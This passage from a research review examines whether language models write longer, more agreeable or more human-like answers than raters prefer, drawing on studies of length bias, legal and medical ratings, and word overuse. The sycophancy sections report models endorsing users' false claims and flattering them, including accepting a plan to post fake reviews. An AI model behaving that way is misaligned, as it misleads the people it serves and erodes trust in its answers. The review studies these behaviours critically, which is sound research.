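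On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias others have reported may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They scored responses only with models, but Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same protocol to build pairs of responses for human raters.

### Reversing which response is longer

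If better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, researchers can create a second set of pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Suppose raters choose the better answer 80% of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds are about 1.39 and 0.41. If quality and length contribute separately to the log-odds, and the length gap is the same in both sets, the effect of quality is the average of the two log-odds, 0.90, and the effect of length is half their difference, 0.49. Raters would then choose the better answer 71% of the time at equal length, and the longer answer 62% of the time at equal quality.

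The estimate depends on changing the lengths without changing the quality. If an editor shortens the better answer by removing a useful example, raters who then prefer it less often may be responding to the missing example rather than the length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had lawyers compare drafts deliberately written at three levels of quality, which is the kind of material needed for reversing the lengths.

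### Why a direction is not a peak

Comparing two amounts of a trait does not show which amount raters like best. In the invented figures below, two groups of raters compare equally accurate answers of 100, 200 and 400 words.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words chosen over 100 | 65% | 65% |
| 200 words chosen over 400 | 70% | 45% |
| 400 words chosen over 100 | 44% | 69% |

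Group A likes 400-word answers less than 100-word or 200-word ones. Group B's liking is still rising at 400 words, so its peak could be there or well beyond. Researchers who tested only 100 and 200 words would find identical preferences in the two groups and might report that both like longer answers.

For group A, if the preference curve has a single peak, it lies somewhere between 100 and 400 words. Three lengths are the fewest that can bracket a peak, but they don't locate it precisely. A parabola through group A's log-odds peaks at about 240 words. If length is plotted on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step, the peak moves to about 190. Whether a model that writes 220 words exceeds the peak therefore depends on the scale used.

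Researchers can sometimes show that a model is past the peak without locating it. If the model writes 400 words and the curve has only one peak, group A's preference for 200 words over 400 is enough. If the model writes 1,000 words, the same votes show that this is too long only if liking does not rise again beyond 400, and group B's votes do not settle whether 1,000 is too long.

Most of the available designs can't find the level of a trait that raters like most. The length terms used by AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena can only rise or only fall as one answer gets longer, so neither could reveal a peak, however many votes were collected. RATE treats a trait as present or absent, so its pairs show only whether the trait helps or hurts.

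*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) comes closer to tracing a curve. The researchers asked one model for answers at a range of target lengths, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29%, so the length control had not removed the influence of length. But an automated judge cast the votes, and a model asked for a longer answer may also change what it includes, so the best-scoring length is not an estimate of the length human raters like most.

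### Measuring the warranted level

An overshoot must also exceed the warranted level, and a second preference score cannot show what that level is. If the raters like padding, another panel may like it too, and their agreement would make the padding look necessary. Automated judges do not solve this problem. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of such judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and report a bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

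When a task has a checkable result, researchers can vary the length of the output and measure how often readers succeed. Suppose 60% of readers can set up a router from 100 words of instructions, and 85% can from either 200 or 400. Of the lengths tested, 200 words is then the warranted level. A model that writes 400 words exceeds that level for both groups of raters in the table. It also exceeds the length group A most prefers, but group B's votes do not show that it exceeds theirs.

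DatologyAI judged answers by whether they were correct. Qwen3.5-4B was right 70.4% of the time and the company's own concise model 69.1%, though Qwen's answers were roughly forty times as long. General wordiness didn't improve accuracy on any type of task. Long step-by-step reasoning did better than the concise model on four of eight types of task among models with 2 billion parameters, but on only one among models with 4 billion. The warranted length may therefore depend on the model as well as the task. However, the company was evaluating its own method of preparing training data, and accuracy scores don't measure whether a reader could follow the answer.

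Legal drafting has no comparable answer key. Yang and colleagues point out that a good brief can lose because the facts are against the client, so the outcome of a case is a poor measure of the writing. They instead prompted a model to produce drafts at three intended levels of quality, and an experienced lawyer helped choose the method. Practising lawyers then assessed the drafts in two ways.

Pairwise choices recovered the intended order much better than scoring against a detailed checklist, with average rank correlations of 0.91 versus 0.15. A checklist is therefore not necessarily a sounder standard than preference, even when experts write it. But the three levels give only an order of quality. To find how long a brief should be, researchers would need drafts of several lengths and a way to judge whether each one serves its purpose.

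## Do models write longer answers than raters prefer?

If a model's typical answer is longer than raters like best, raters should tend to prefer its shorter answers to its longer ones when the answers are otherwise alike. Crowdworkers, lawyers and doctors have all tended to prefer models' longer answers. But the longer answers usually differed in content too, which weakens the evidence that raters preferred the length itself.

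### Short chat answers

The broadest evidence comes from PRISM, a public collection of ratings that crowdworkers gave to chat models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these replies from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people in 35 countries.

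A regression related the ratings to twelve features of the text, including length, lists and headings, and refusal language. It compared replies to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each reply, because better models might write more. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest figure for any feature. Relevance to the message came next at 3.69 points, and the figure for lists and headings was 1.93. The effect of length is modest, since a participant's ratings of the replies to one message typically spanned 52 points.

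Later in each conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model. Longer replies still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. This comparison removes most differences between models, but one reply may still have contained more information than the other. Participants tended to describe their chosen reply as more factual and as covering more viewpoints when it was longer than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of these impressions.

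Participants' preference for longer replies was stronger when the opening message was long and when the conversation was about a controversial topic. It also varied between people. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average effect of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these effects follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter replies when the other features are equal. Most participants had only about six conversations, which is too few to reliably identify the ones who prefer shorter replies.

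Participants also wrote comments after each conversation. An automatic search of these comments found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed replies, and 7% asked at least once for shorter ones. A human check suggested that the search caught only about a fifth of the requests of each kind, so the true percentages are probably higher, but requests for more length or detail still seem to have been more common.

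People who asked for shorter replies gave length less weight when rating their other conversations. The estimated difference was 6.16 points between someone who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations and someone who never made requests about length. That would roughly cancel the usual preference for longer replies, although very few people can have asked that often. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations.

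Before the conversations, a survey asked participants how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety, but not about length. Their relative priorities among these attributes did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would do better to ask about length directly or observe people's choices.

The main limitation is that PRISM's replies were short. Response length was capped, and the median was 57 words. Raters who prefer longer replies in this range may still find 400 words too many. The regression cannot show whether they do, because it uses the logarithm of the word count and so assumes that going from 300 to 600 words has the same effect as going from 50 to 100. Like the length terms in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, it cannot identify a length beyond which raters' preference starts to fall.

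### Long legal drafts

The legal drafts that Yang and colleagues used were much longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, for 30 tasks from commercial practice such as analysing a court's order or revising an indemnification clause, and 51 lawyers assessed them. The three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) were meant to differ in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

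The lawyers picked the draft with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. The draft intended to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time, so always choosing the longer draft would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. Excellent drafts were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

To separate the two influences, the researchers reversed which draft was longer. They kept each excellent draft and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 judgements on reversed versions of pairs they had seen before.

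| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent draft chosen when longer | Excellent draft chosen when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much length contributed, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent drafts exactly as much as being shorter later hurt them, and that nothing else had changed. The excellent drafts' original win rate was 20.3 percentage points above an even split. Half of the drop after the reversal is 13.3 points, so length is associated with about 66% of the original advantage. The same calculation in log-odds, as in the earlier example of reversed lengths, gives 65%. Both figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the share of about 44% to 94%.

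Yang and colleagues warn that this need not be a bias. Good legal work often deals with edge cases and competing interpretations, which take space. The new drafts may also have differed from the old ones in substance. A typical intermediate draft had to become about three times as long, and a model asked for that many extra words will probably make more points.

Some lawyers may nonetheless have used length as a shortcut. The median comparison took under two minutes, and the researchers suggest that favouring longer drafts may partly explain this speed. A larger difference in length did not clearly make the longer draft more likely to win. The better draft won 64.0% of comparisons when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% when it was at least 962. The lawyers may have noticed which draft was longer without giving much weight to the size of the gap. Their preference for length may also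 have levelled off as drafts grew.

The reversal also gives some information about the lawyers' peak, because it tests drafts longer than the excellent ones. The lawyers chose these new, longest drafts 56.3% of the time. If the new drafts were no better in substance, the lawyers must have preferred the extra length, and if their preference has a single peak, it lies beyond the length of the excellent drafts. This is tentative evidence that the excellent drafts were not too long for the lawyers. However, the majority was small and came from only 12 people, and the length of drafts written under special instructions may differ from what the model writes by default.

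### Does the extra length improve the answer?

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between answers to medical questions. The choices were made by at least 736 clinicians, who did not know which of 13 models had written each answer. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure. These scores can be used to check whether the longer answers that clinicians preferred were also better.

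Winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones. However, clinicians gave failing scores for accuracy to 50% of long answers and 24% of short ones, and the figures for harmlessness were similar. These results might suggest that clinicians were choosing longer answers at the expense of safety.

However, clinicians rarely chose against their own scores. In a subset of about 5,200 comparisons with complete data, they rated the chosen answer less accurate than the rejected one in only 2.1% and more harmful in 4.0%. They rated it no more accurate in 39.0% and no safer in 46.0%, mostly because the scores were tied, so length or presentation could have decided many of those choices.

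The high failure rate among long answers may come from difficult questions, which could lead a model to write more and make more mistakes without the extra words causing any of them. Answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often, with the failure rate for accuracy rising from 24% to 39%. Models did not all receive the same tasks, and some had to interpret images of heart traces, where 87% of answers failed on accuracy.

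Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, accounting for 51.6% of the explained preference against 48.3%, by the researchers' estimate. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the clinicians themselves had scored clarity and completeness, and a complete medical answer is often a better one. The two groups of features also overlap, since combining them improved the prediction by much less than the sum of their separate contributions.

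Long answers may also be harder to judge, because mistakes in them are easier to miss. Clinicians' preferences among models correlated with the models' accuracy when answers were short (rank correlation 0.62), but not when they were long (0.01). However, a comparison of about a dozen models with different tasks is weak support for this explanation.

Length can also be assessed by how well readers notice a model's errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals a set of 15 reasoning problems with GPT-5's answers and explanations, and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven cases, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning before it intact. They divided the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long thirds.

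Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They accepted correct responses 72% to 81% of the time, with little difference between lengths. If the pattern is real, a long response is longer than warranted for a reader who needs to check the model's work, even though it has no more than 150 words.

The study is too small to establish this. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, running from 36% to 71% for medium responses and from 17% to 49% for long ones. There were only seven wrong answers across the three groups, an average of two or three in each, so one unusually obvious mistake could have produced much of the difference. The researchers also did not write the same explanation at several lengths, so the medium responses may have differed from the others in more than length.

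Friedman and colleagues did not measure which responses people liked. They cite an earlier experiment on AI help with note-taking, in which people preferred the most help but got better test results with a moderate amount. That experiment varied the amount of help rather than the length of answers, but if length works similarly, the length raters like most would be longer than is warranted.

### How much do models write?

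Excess length is easiest to measure when a few words would be enough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a test made up of 304 prompts that need only a brief reply. Of these, 126 are factual questions with a short answer, 118 are requests for one line of code or a single command, and 60 are empty or vague messages, such as "help", that call for a short request for clarification.

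For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was correct and clear, then counted how many more characters a model used. For example, if the shortest answer to a question about the capital of Australia is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has an excess of 29 characters. The researchers took the median excess in each of the three groups of prompts and averaged the medians, which keeps a few extremely long replies from dominating a model's score.

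Across 76 models, the median excess length varied about tenfold. Models often responded to vague messages with material the user had not asked for, and surrounded one-line commands with explanations and formatting. Other models answered the same prompts far more briefly, so the prompts do not explain most of the excess.

The shortest answer is only a minimum, and a longer one may be warranted. Someone who asks for a command that deletes files may benefit from a one-line warning, which would count as excess. Raters may also find a single word abrupt and prefer a full sentence. A tenfold spread means the models cannot all be close to the length raters like best, but the test does not show which ones exceed it.

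Extra length is more clearly excessive when it makes an answer worse. Borisov and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chiang and Lee, who gave models arithmetic questions whose answers already appeared in the prompt. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out longer calculations than the questions warranted and often made mistakes, so they were less accurate than if they had answered briefly and directly. The study does not show whether people would have liked the calculations, which might look careful to a rater who missed the mistake.

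Models may also write more when they are uncertain. In another study that Borisov and colleagues cite, models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and did so more often when their measured uncertainty was high. GPT-4 did this in about half of its answers on some tasks. Uncertainty could therefore explain some excess length even if raters had never favoured long answers.

Models also produce more text than they used to. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. On benchmark questions, average output grew about 2.2 times a year among models that answer directly and about five times a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem before giving their final answer. Reasoning models now produce about eight times as many tokens as models that answer directly.

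Much of a reasoning model's output is working that a user may never read. A preference for 120-word answers is not evidence of how long that working should be, so total token counts are a poor measure of whether answers are longer than raters prefer. The total can also depend on a setting. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that moving OpenAI's control for reasoning effort from medium to high increases output by a factor of about 1.6.

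Preference training can lengthen the working even when the reward model scores only the final answer, because more working may lead to a better answer. Developers can counteract this by comparing the responses to each prompt and giving the shorter ones a small bonus and the longer ones a penalty. They can adjust for the length of the working and the final answer separately, and give a further bonus only to short responses that also score well. The final length then depends partly on the size of these adjustments, so a model may be concise even if its raters preferred long answers.

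Older experiments give more direct evidence that selection can favour length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Singhal and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF gave chat models over models trained only on example answers. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of preference training in those experiments came from longer answers.

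If longer answers improved a model's results in comparisons, judges preferred them to its earlier, shorter answers, which does not suggest an overshoot. The model could have gone slightly past the length judges liked most and still come out ahead, as the straight-line model did in the worked example at β = 2. But the more of the total gain that length explains, the less plausible it is that answers became so long that judges disliked them.

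### Has anyone shown an overshoot in length?

None of the studies reported here measures the rater peak, the warranted level and the output level on the same prompts. None measures how much people like otherwise matched answers at three or more lengths. The reversed legal drafts come closest, because they add a third length to the original pairs, but their substance probably changed with their length.

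The available human judgements are some evidence against models writing longer answers than raters prefer, for the kinds of answer that people judged. In PRISM and in the legal and medical comparisons, people tended to prefer the longer of the answers that models wrote. If those answers had typically been far longer than the length raters like best, and similar in content, people should have tended to prefer the shorter ones.

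Differences in content could still hide raters' dislike of extra words. Suppose a longer answer makes one more useful point, which adds 0.6 to its log-odds of winning, while its extra words subtract 0.2. Raters would choose the longer answer about 60% of the time, even though they would prefer the same points in fewer words. If a model added the words without the extra point, its longer answer would win only about 45% of the time. Most of the studies could not separate these cases, and the legal study did so only by assuming that rewriting a draft left its substance unchanged.

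Models seem most likely to exceed the length raters prefer on simple requests, where one word or one line may be enough. The wordiest models probably write more than these requests warrant, but YapBench contains no ratings of answers at different lengths. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations of simple events, so raters probably prefer short answers here, but the research doesn't show how short.

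PRISM has plenty of ratings, but they can't show whether models answer simple requests at greater length than people prefer. About 61% of its conversations were about the participants' values or a controversial topic, where a one-word answer would rarely be enough. To test simple requests, researchers could show people several versions of each YapBench answer, from the minimal one through a full sentence to a long paragraph, and compare the length they like best with the length of the models' answers.

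## Are models more agreeable and human-like than raters prefer?

How long an answer should be depends mainly on the question, but how far it should agree with the user also depends on whether the user is right. A model should agree with a user who writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and correct one who writes that it is Sydney. A model that agrees with 70% of what users tell it may therefore be serving them well or misleading them, depending on how often they are right. A vote for the more agreeable of two responses is ambiguous for the same reason.

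To apply the criterion, researchers therefore have to separate prompts by whether the user's claim is true. Any endorsement of a false claim is excessive, but researchers still have to find out whether raters like it. Many conversations contain no checkable claim. For example, a person who describes a quarrel with a friend may need sympathy, criticism or some of each, and there is no agreed standard for how much.

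### Choosing between endorsement and correction

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure.

The researchers looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices between responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used a regression to test how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Crowdworkers also tended to favor truthful responses.

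In a more direct test, crowdworkers compared two responses to a user who held one of 266 misconceptions. One response corrected the user and explained the error, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the top scorer among 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. Their choices suggest that when a user makes a false claim, the response raters like most is closer to correction than to endorsement. People who actually held the misconceptions might have chosen differently.

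Selecting responses with the reward model for Claude 2 had mixed effects. Keeping the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made a model less likely to adopt an answer the user suggested or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a piece of writing to match the user's opinion of it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues inferred that earlier training had probably contributed.

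### A grader that checks whether the user is right

The regression on HH-RLHF did not sort the users' claims into true and false. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, did so with an automated grader. A language model first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or faith, or unverifiable. It then places the response on a scale of agreeability:

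- 0: strong challenge
- 1: soft challenge
- 2: clarifying questions
- 3: neutral
- 4: omission of a relevant concern
- 5: implicit validation
- 6: explicit validation

The grader flags inappropriate agreement when a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, not when it merely expresses sympathy. In one of the researchers' examples, a tenant whose daughter fell ill from mould wants to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. A good response can share the tenant's anger and suggest one honest review, while a sycophantic one accepts the whole plan as just telling people what happened.

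On 299 responses, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the majority considered acceptable, so the absolute rates of inappropriate agreement it produced are probably somewhat too high.

The researchers applied it to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors voted on answers to their own messages. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries picked one of four responses, and the researchers compared each pick with the other three.

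| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreeability (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback (points) | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

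Each gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response showed more of the trait, minus the percentage in which it showed less. Ties account for the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Without ties, raters in both datasets chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, compared with about 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the gap in agreeability was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When only one response showed inappropriate agreement, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters more strongly disliked being wrongly contradicted. When only one response pushed back without good reason, they chose it 26% of the time. A model trained on these votes could become more agreeable partly by learning not to contradict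 users who are right, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it might also learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

### Invalid moral claims

The three collections differ most on invalid claims about morality or other people's conduct. The gap in agreeability was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena gap suggests that people reward flattery, but a preference for tactful corrections over blunt ones would also produce a positive gap, because the grader scores a soft challenge higher than a strong one.

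Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to differences in the raters' tasks. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick the response they like, while an annotator recruited for a study of values may judge more carefully. The large gap also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters are most drawn to agreement when they judge responses to their own prompts. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because the collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

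In some parts of Community Alignment, raters preferred less agreement. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, the gap was −7.7 points. For contested claims of this kind, it was −14.2 points among annotators in the United States. If liking has a single peak, the more agreeable responses may often have been past it. However, the American figure comes from only 89 choices among four responses (267 comparisons), and it is the most extreme of 16 results for that group.

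The grader adds further uncertainty to small categories like these. The overall direction was the same in all three collections with either of two other language models as the grader. But when judging which of two responses was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two of the three graders gave the same answer for only 54 to 61% of response pairs.

### Agreement that rises by other routes

Pressure to agree can also come from language models that score responses against written criteria, a method many developers now use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could reward sycophancy. They searched a list of about 3,600 values for ones likely to have this effect and chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote the scoring criteria without any instruction about sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony favoured responses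 that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The training method draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, 2.95 points more than the 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. Training with a neutral judge, which used ordinary criteria, resulted in 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

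The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500. This is good evidence of selection by the judge's score. The experiment doesn't show how common such criteria are, because the researchers had looked for troublesome values, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. No human rated the resulting models, so it is also unknown whether people would have liked the extra agreement.

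Agreement can rise without further training. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages that invite an assistant to endorse a doubtful claim and sent them to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing the user. A matching description placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate.

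An assistant that remembers its users could therefore agree with them more than raters prefer, even if the same model without the memory agreed less than raters prefer. Training may have made the model sensitive to descriptions of users, but adding the memory raises its agreement without any further optimisation. A fair test for an overshoot would give the model the same information about the user that it had when raters judged it. The synthetic profiles in this experiment were unusually clear and relevant, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

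Sycophancy can also come from earlier training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models across their published training stages. After training on example responses but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a later stage, which rewarded verifiable answers.

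Raters may still have had an indirect influence. Many of the example responses came from other language models that had been through preference training. The chosen responses in the preference data also scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure taken from the models' internal activity. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

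### Sympathy and tact in personal advice

The Meta grader works only when there is a claim whose validity it can assess. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a broader behaviour, the excessive protection of a person's self-image. The study gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice and used GPT-4o to check their answers and existing human answers for four behaviours. It also compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets.

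| Behaviour | Models | Human answers | More common in preferred responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% | Yes |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% | Yes |
| Suggesting ways to cope rather than change the situation | 53% | 17% | No clear difference |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% | No clear difference |

The human answers are a useful comparison, but they do not establish a warranted level, because strangers giving advice online may be too blunt. Cheng and colleagues do not treat the answers as correct either. The answers also do not show the rater peak, since the researchers did not ask anyone whether they liked the human answers better.

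Raters' choices could help explain the high rates of validation and hedging, so models may simply be giving people what they like. Those choices less obviously explain why models accept the user's framing, which was no more common in preferred responses. But if nearly every response accepts the framing, raters rarely get to choose one that questions it, and a real preference would be hard to detect. The published version of 2026 extended the comparison to four collections, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

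Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Cheng, in which users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people. If that is typical, raters may prefer much more sycophancy in such advice than is warranted. A model could then flatter people to their detriment without exceeding what raters prefer.

### Human-like tone

Raters' choices point the other way for human-like tone. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, scored this trait with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The score, HumT, compares how probable GPT-2 finds a text when it follows "He said" or "She said" with how probable it finds the same text after "It said":

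HumT = log(probability after "He said" or "She said" / probability after "It said").

A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, and a piece of code scores below zero. High-scoring text tended to use first-person pronouns and warm language. The scores agreed reasonably well with the judgements of four human annotators.

Across five collections of preference data, preferred responses had lower average human-likeness scores than rejected ones. The difference was largest in PRISM, where the ratio inside the score's logarithm was about 4% lower for preferred responses. The paper's worked calculation gives the two PRISM averages in the reverse order, but this appears to be a mistake, because preferred responses score lower in the rest of its results. Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies scoring about 3% higher, though this difference was not statistically significant.

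The raters may have been reacting to something other than tone. More human-like responses also tended to be shorter, and PRISM's participants generally preferred longer replies. In one published pair, a model asked for its age claims to be 30, while the preferred response explains that it is an AI. A rater could reject the age claim because it is false. The comparison held the prompt constant but did not adjust for length or accuracy.

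Human-like tone is also distinct from sympathy. *Social Sycophancy* found that preferred responses to requests for advice contained more emotional validation, but in votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were less human-like on every topic. The datasets overlap, so different raters are unlikely to explain the whole contrast. People may like being told that their feelings are understandable but dislike a program that claims to share them.

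### What happened when researchers reduced the tone

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on 500 pairs in which the preferred response was also the less human-like one, a method they call DumT. The model's tone became less human-like. Its results on a standard test improved overall but worsened in the chat section, where the correct answers tend to be more human-like.

Three people chose between the new model's answer and the original model's for 500 prompts on which the new answer was clearly less human-like. The majority preferred the new answer for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging. Others found it too friendly, or objected to an AI saying it was sorry when it has no feelings. The new answers also left out pleasantries and gave more information in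 fewer words, so the choice was not about tone alone.

A near tie fits several preference curves. Raters may barely care about this amount of change. Their preference may peak between the two levels, with one model slightly too human-like and the other not quite human-like enough. Or two groups of raters could want opposite things, so that their preferences cancel out in the average.

A control model is a better clue to the role of optimisation. The researchers trained it on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone, and its tone also became less human-like than the original model's. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct was more human-like than raters wanted, this training moved it towards what they wanted, as in the worked example that began with 320-word answers.

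### A direction of preference without a peak

None of the studies reported here identifies the level of agreement, praise, warmth or human-like tone that raters most prefer, so none shows that a model exceeds it. The Meta grader's seven levels could in principle show how preference changes with agreeableness, but the published gaps record only which response was more agreeable. DumT compared only two amounts of human-like tone. Public complaints about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 suggest that a model can become too flattering for some users, but they don't show how much agreement those users would have liked.

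The best case that models agree more than raters prefer concerns false factual claims. Models endorse some of these claims when they should endorse none, and crowdworkers in a study by Sharma and colleagues usually preferred a correction. But the study's sycophantic responses came from a model instructed to agree, so the experiment did not compare raters' preferences with how much any assistant normally agrees.

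As with lists, strong training on an accurate reward could make endorsement common even if raters favoured it only slightly. Chatbot Arena's votes are weak evidence of such a preference, but in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched comparisons, people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time, which gives less reason to assume one.

A model's average agreeability could also mislead. Suppose raters prefer a soft challenge to false claims, which scores 1 on the Meta scale. A model that strongly challenges 80% of false claims and explicitly endorses the other 20% has an average score of 1.2, just above the score raters prefer. But most of its responses are blunter than raters want, and the rest are far too agreeable. For false claims, researchers would learn more from the share of responses above and below the preferred score than from the average.

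## Do raters like the words and formatting that models overuse?

A model should never endorse a false claim, but there is no such rule for how often it should use a correct English word like "delve". Researchers usually judge a model's vocabulary against human writing. This comparison can show that the model's style is unusual, but it can't show how often the model should use a word or what frequency raters like most, because people may like reading "delve" even if they seldom write it.

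### Twenty-one words in scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They listed 50 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had, including "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores". "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, compared with 0.3 in PubMed.

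Most of the 21 words were also far rarer in Wikipedia and in news text, so the model was probably not just reproducing word frequencies from its training data. Juzek and Ward then compared Llama 2 before and after Meta tuned it for chat. The untuned version predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly less well than human ones, while the chat version predicted them better. This suggests that something in the tuning contributes to the overuse. However, ChatGPT's abstracts differed from the human ones in more than these words, and the tuning used example responses as well as human choices.

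The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT-written abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words and the other with none. After exclusions, 607 choices remained across 30 pairs. Participants chose the abstracts without the words slightly more often, but their choices did not differ significantly from those on control pairs in which neither abstract had the words (p = 0.174).

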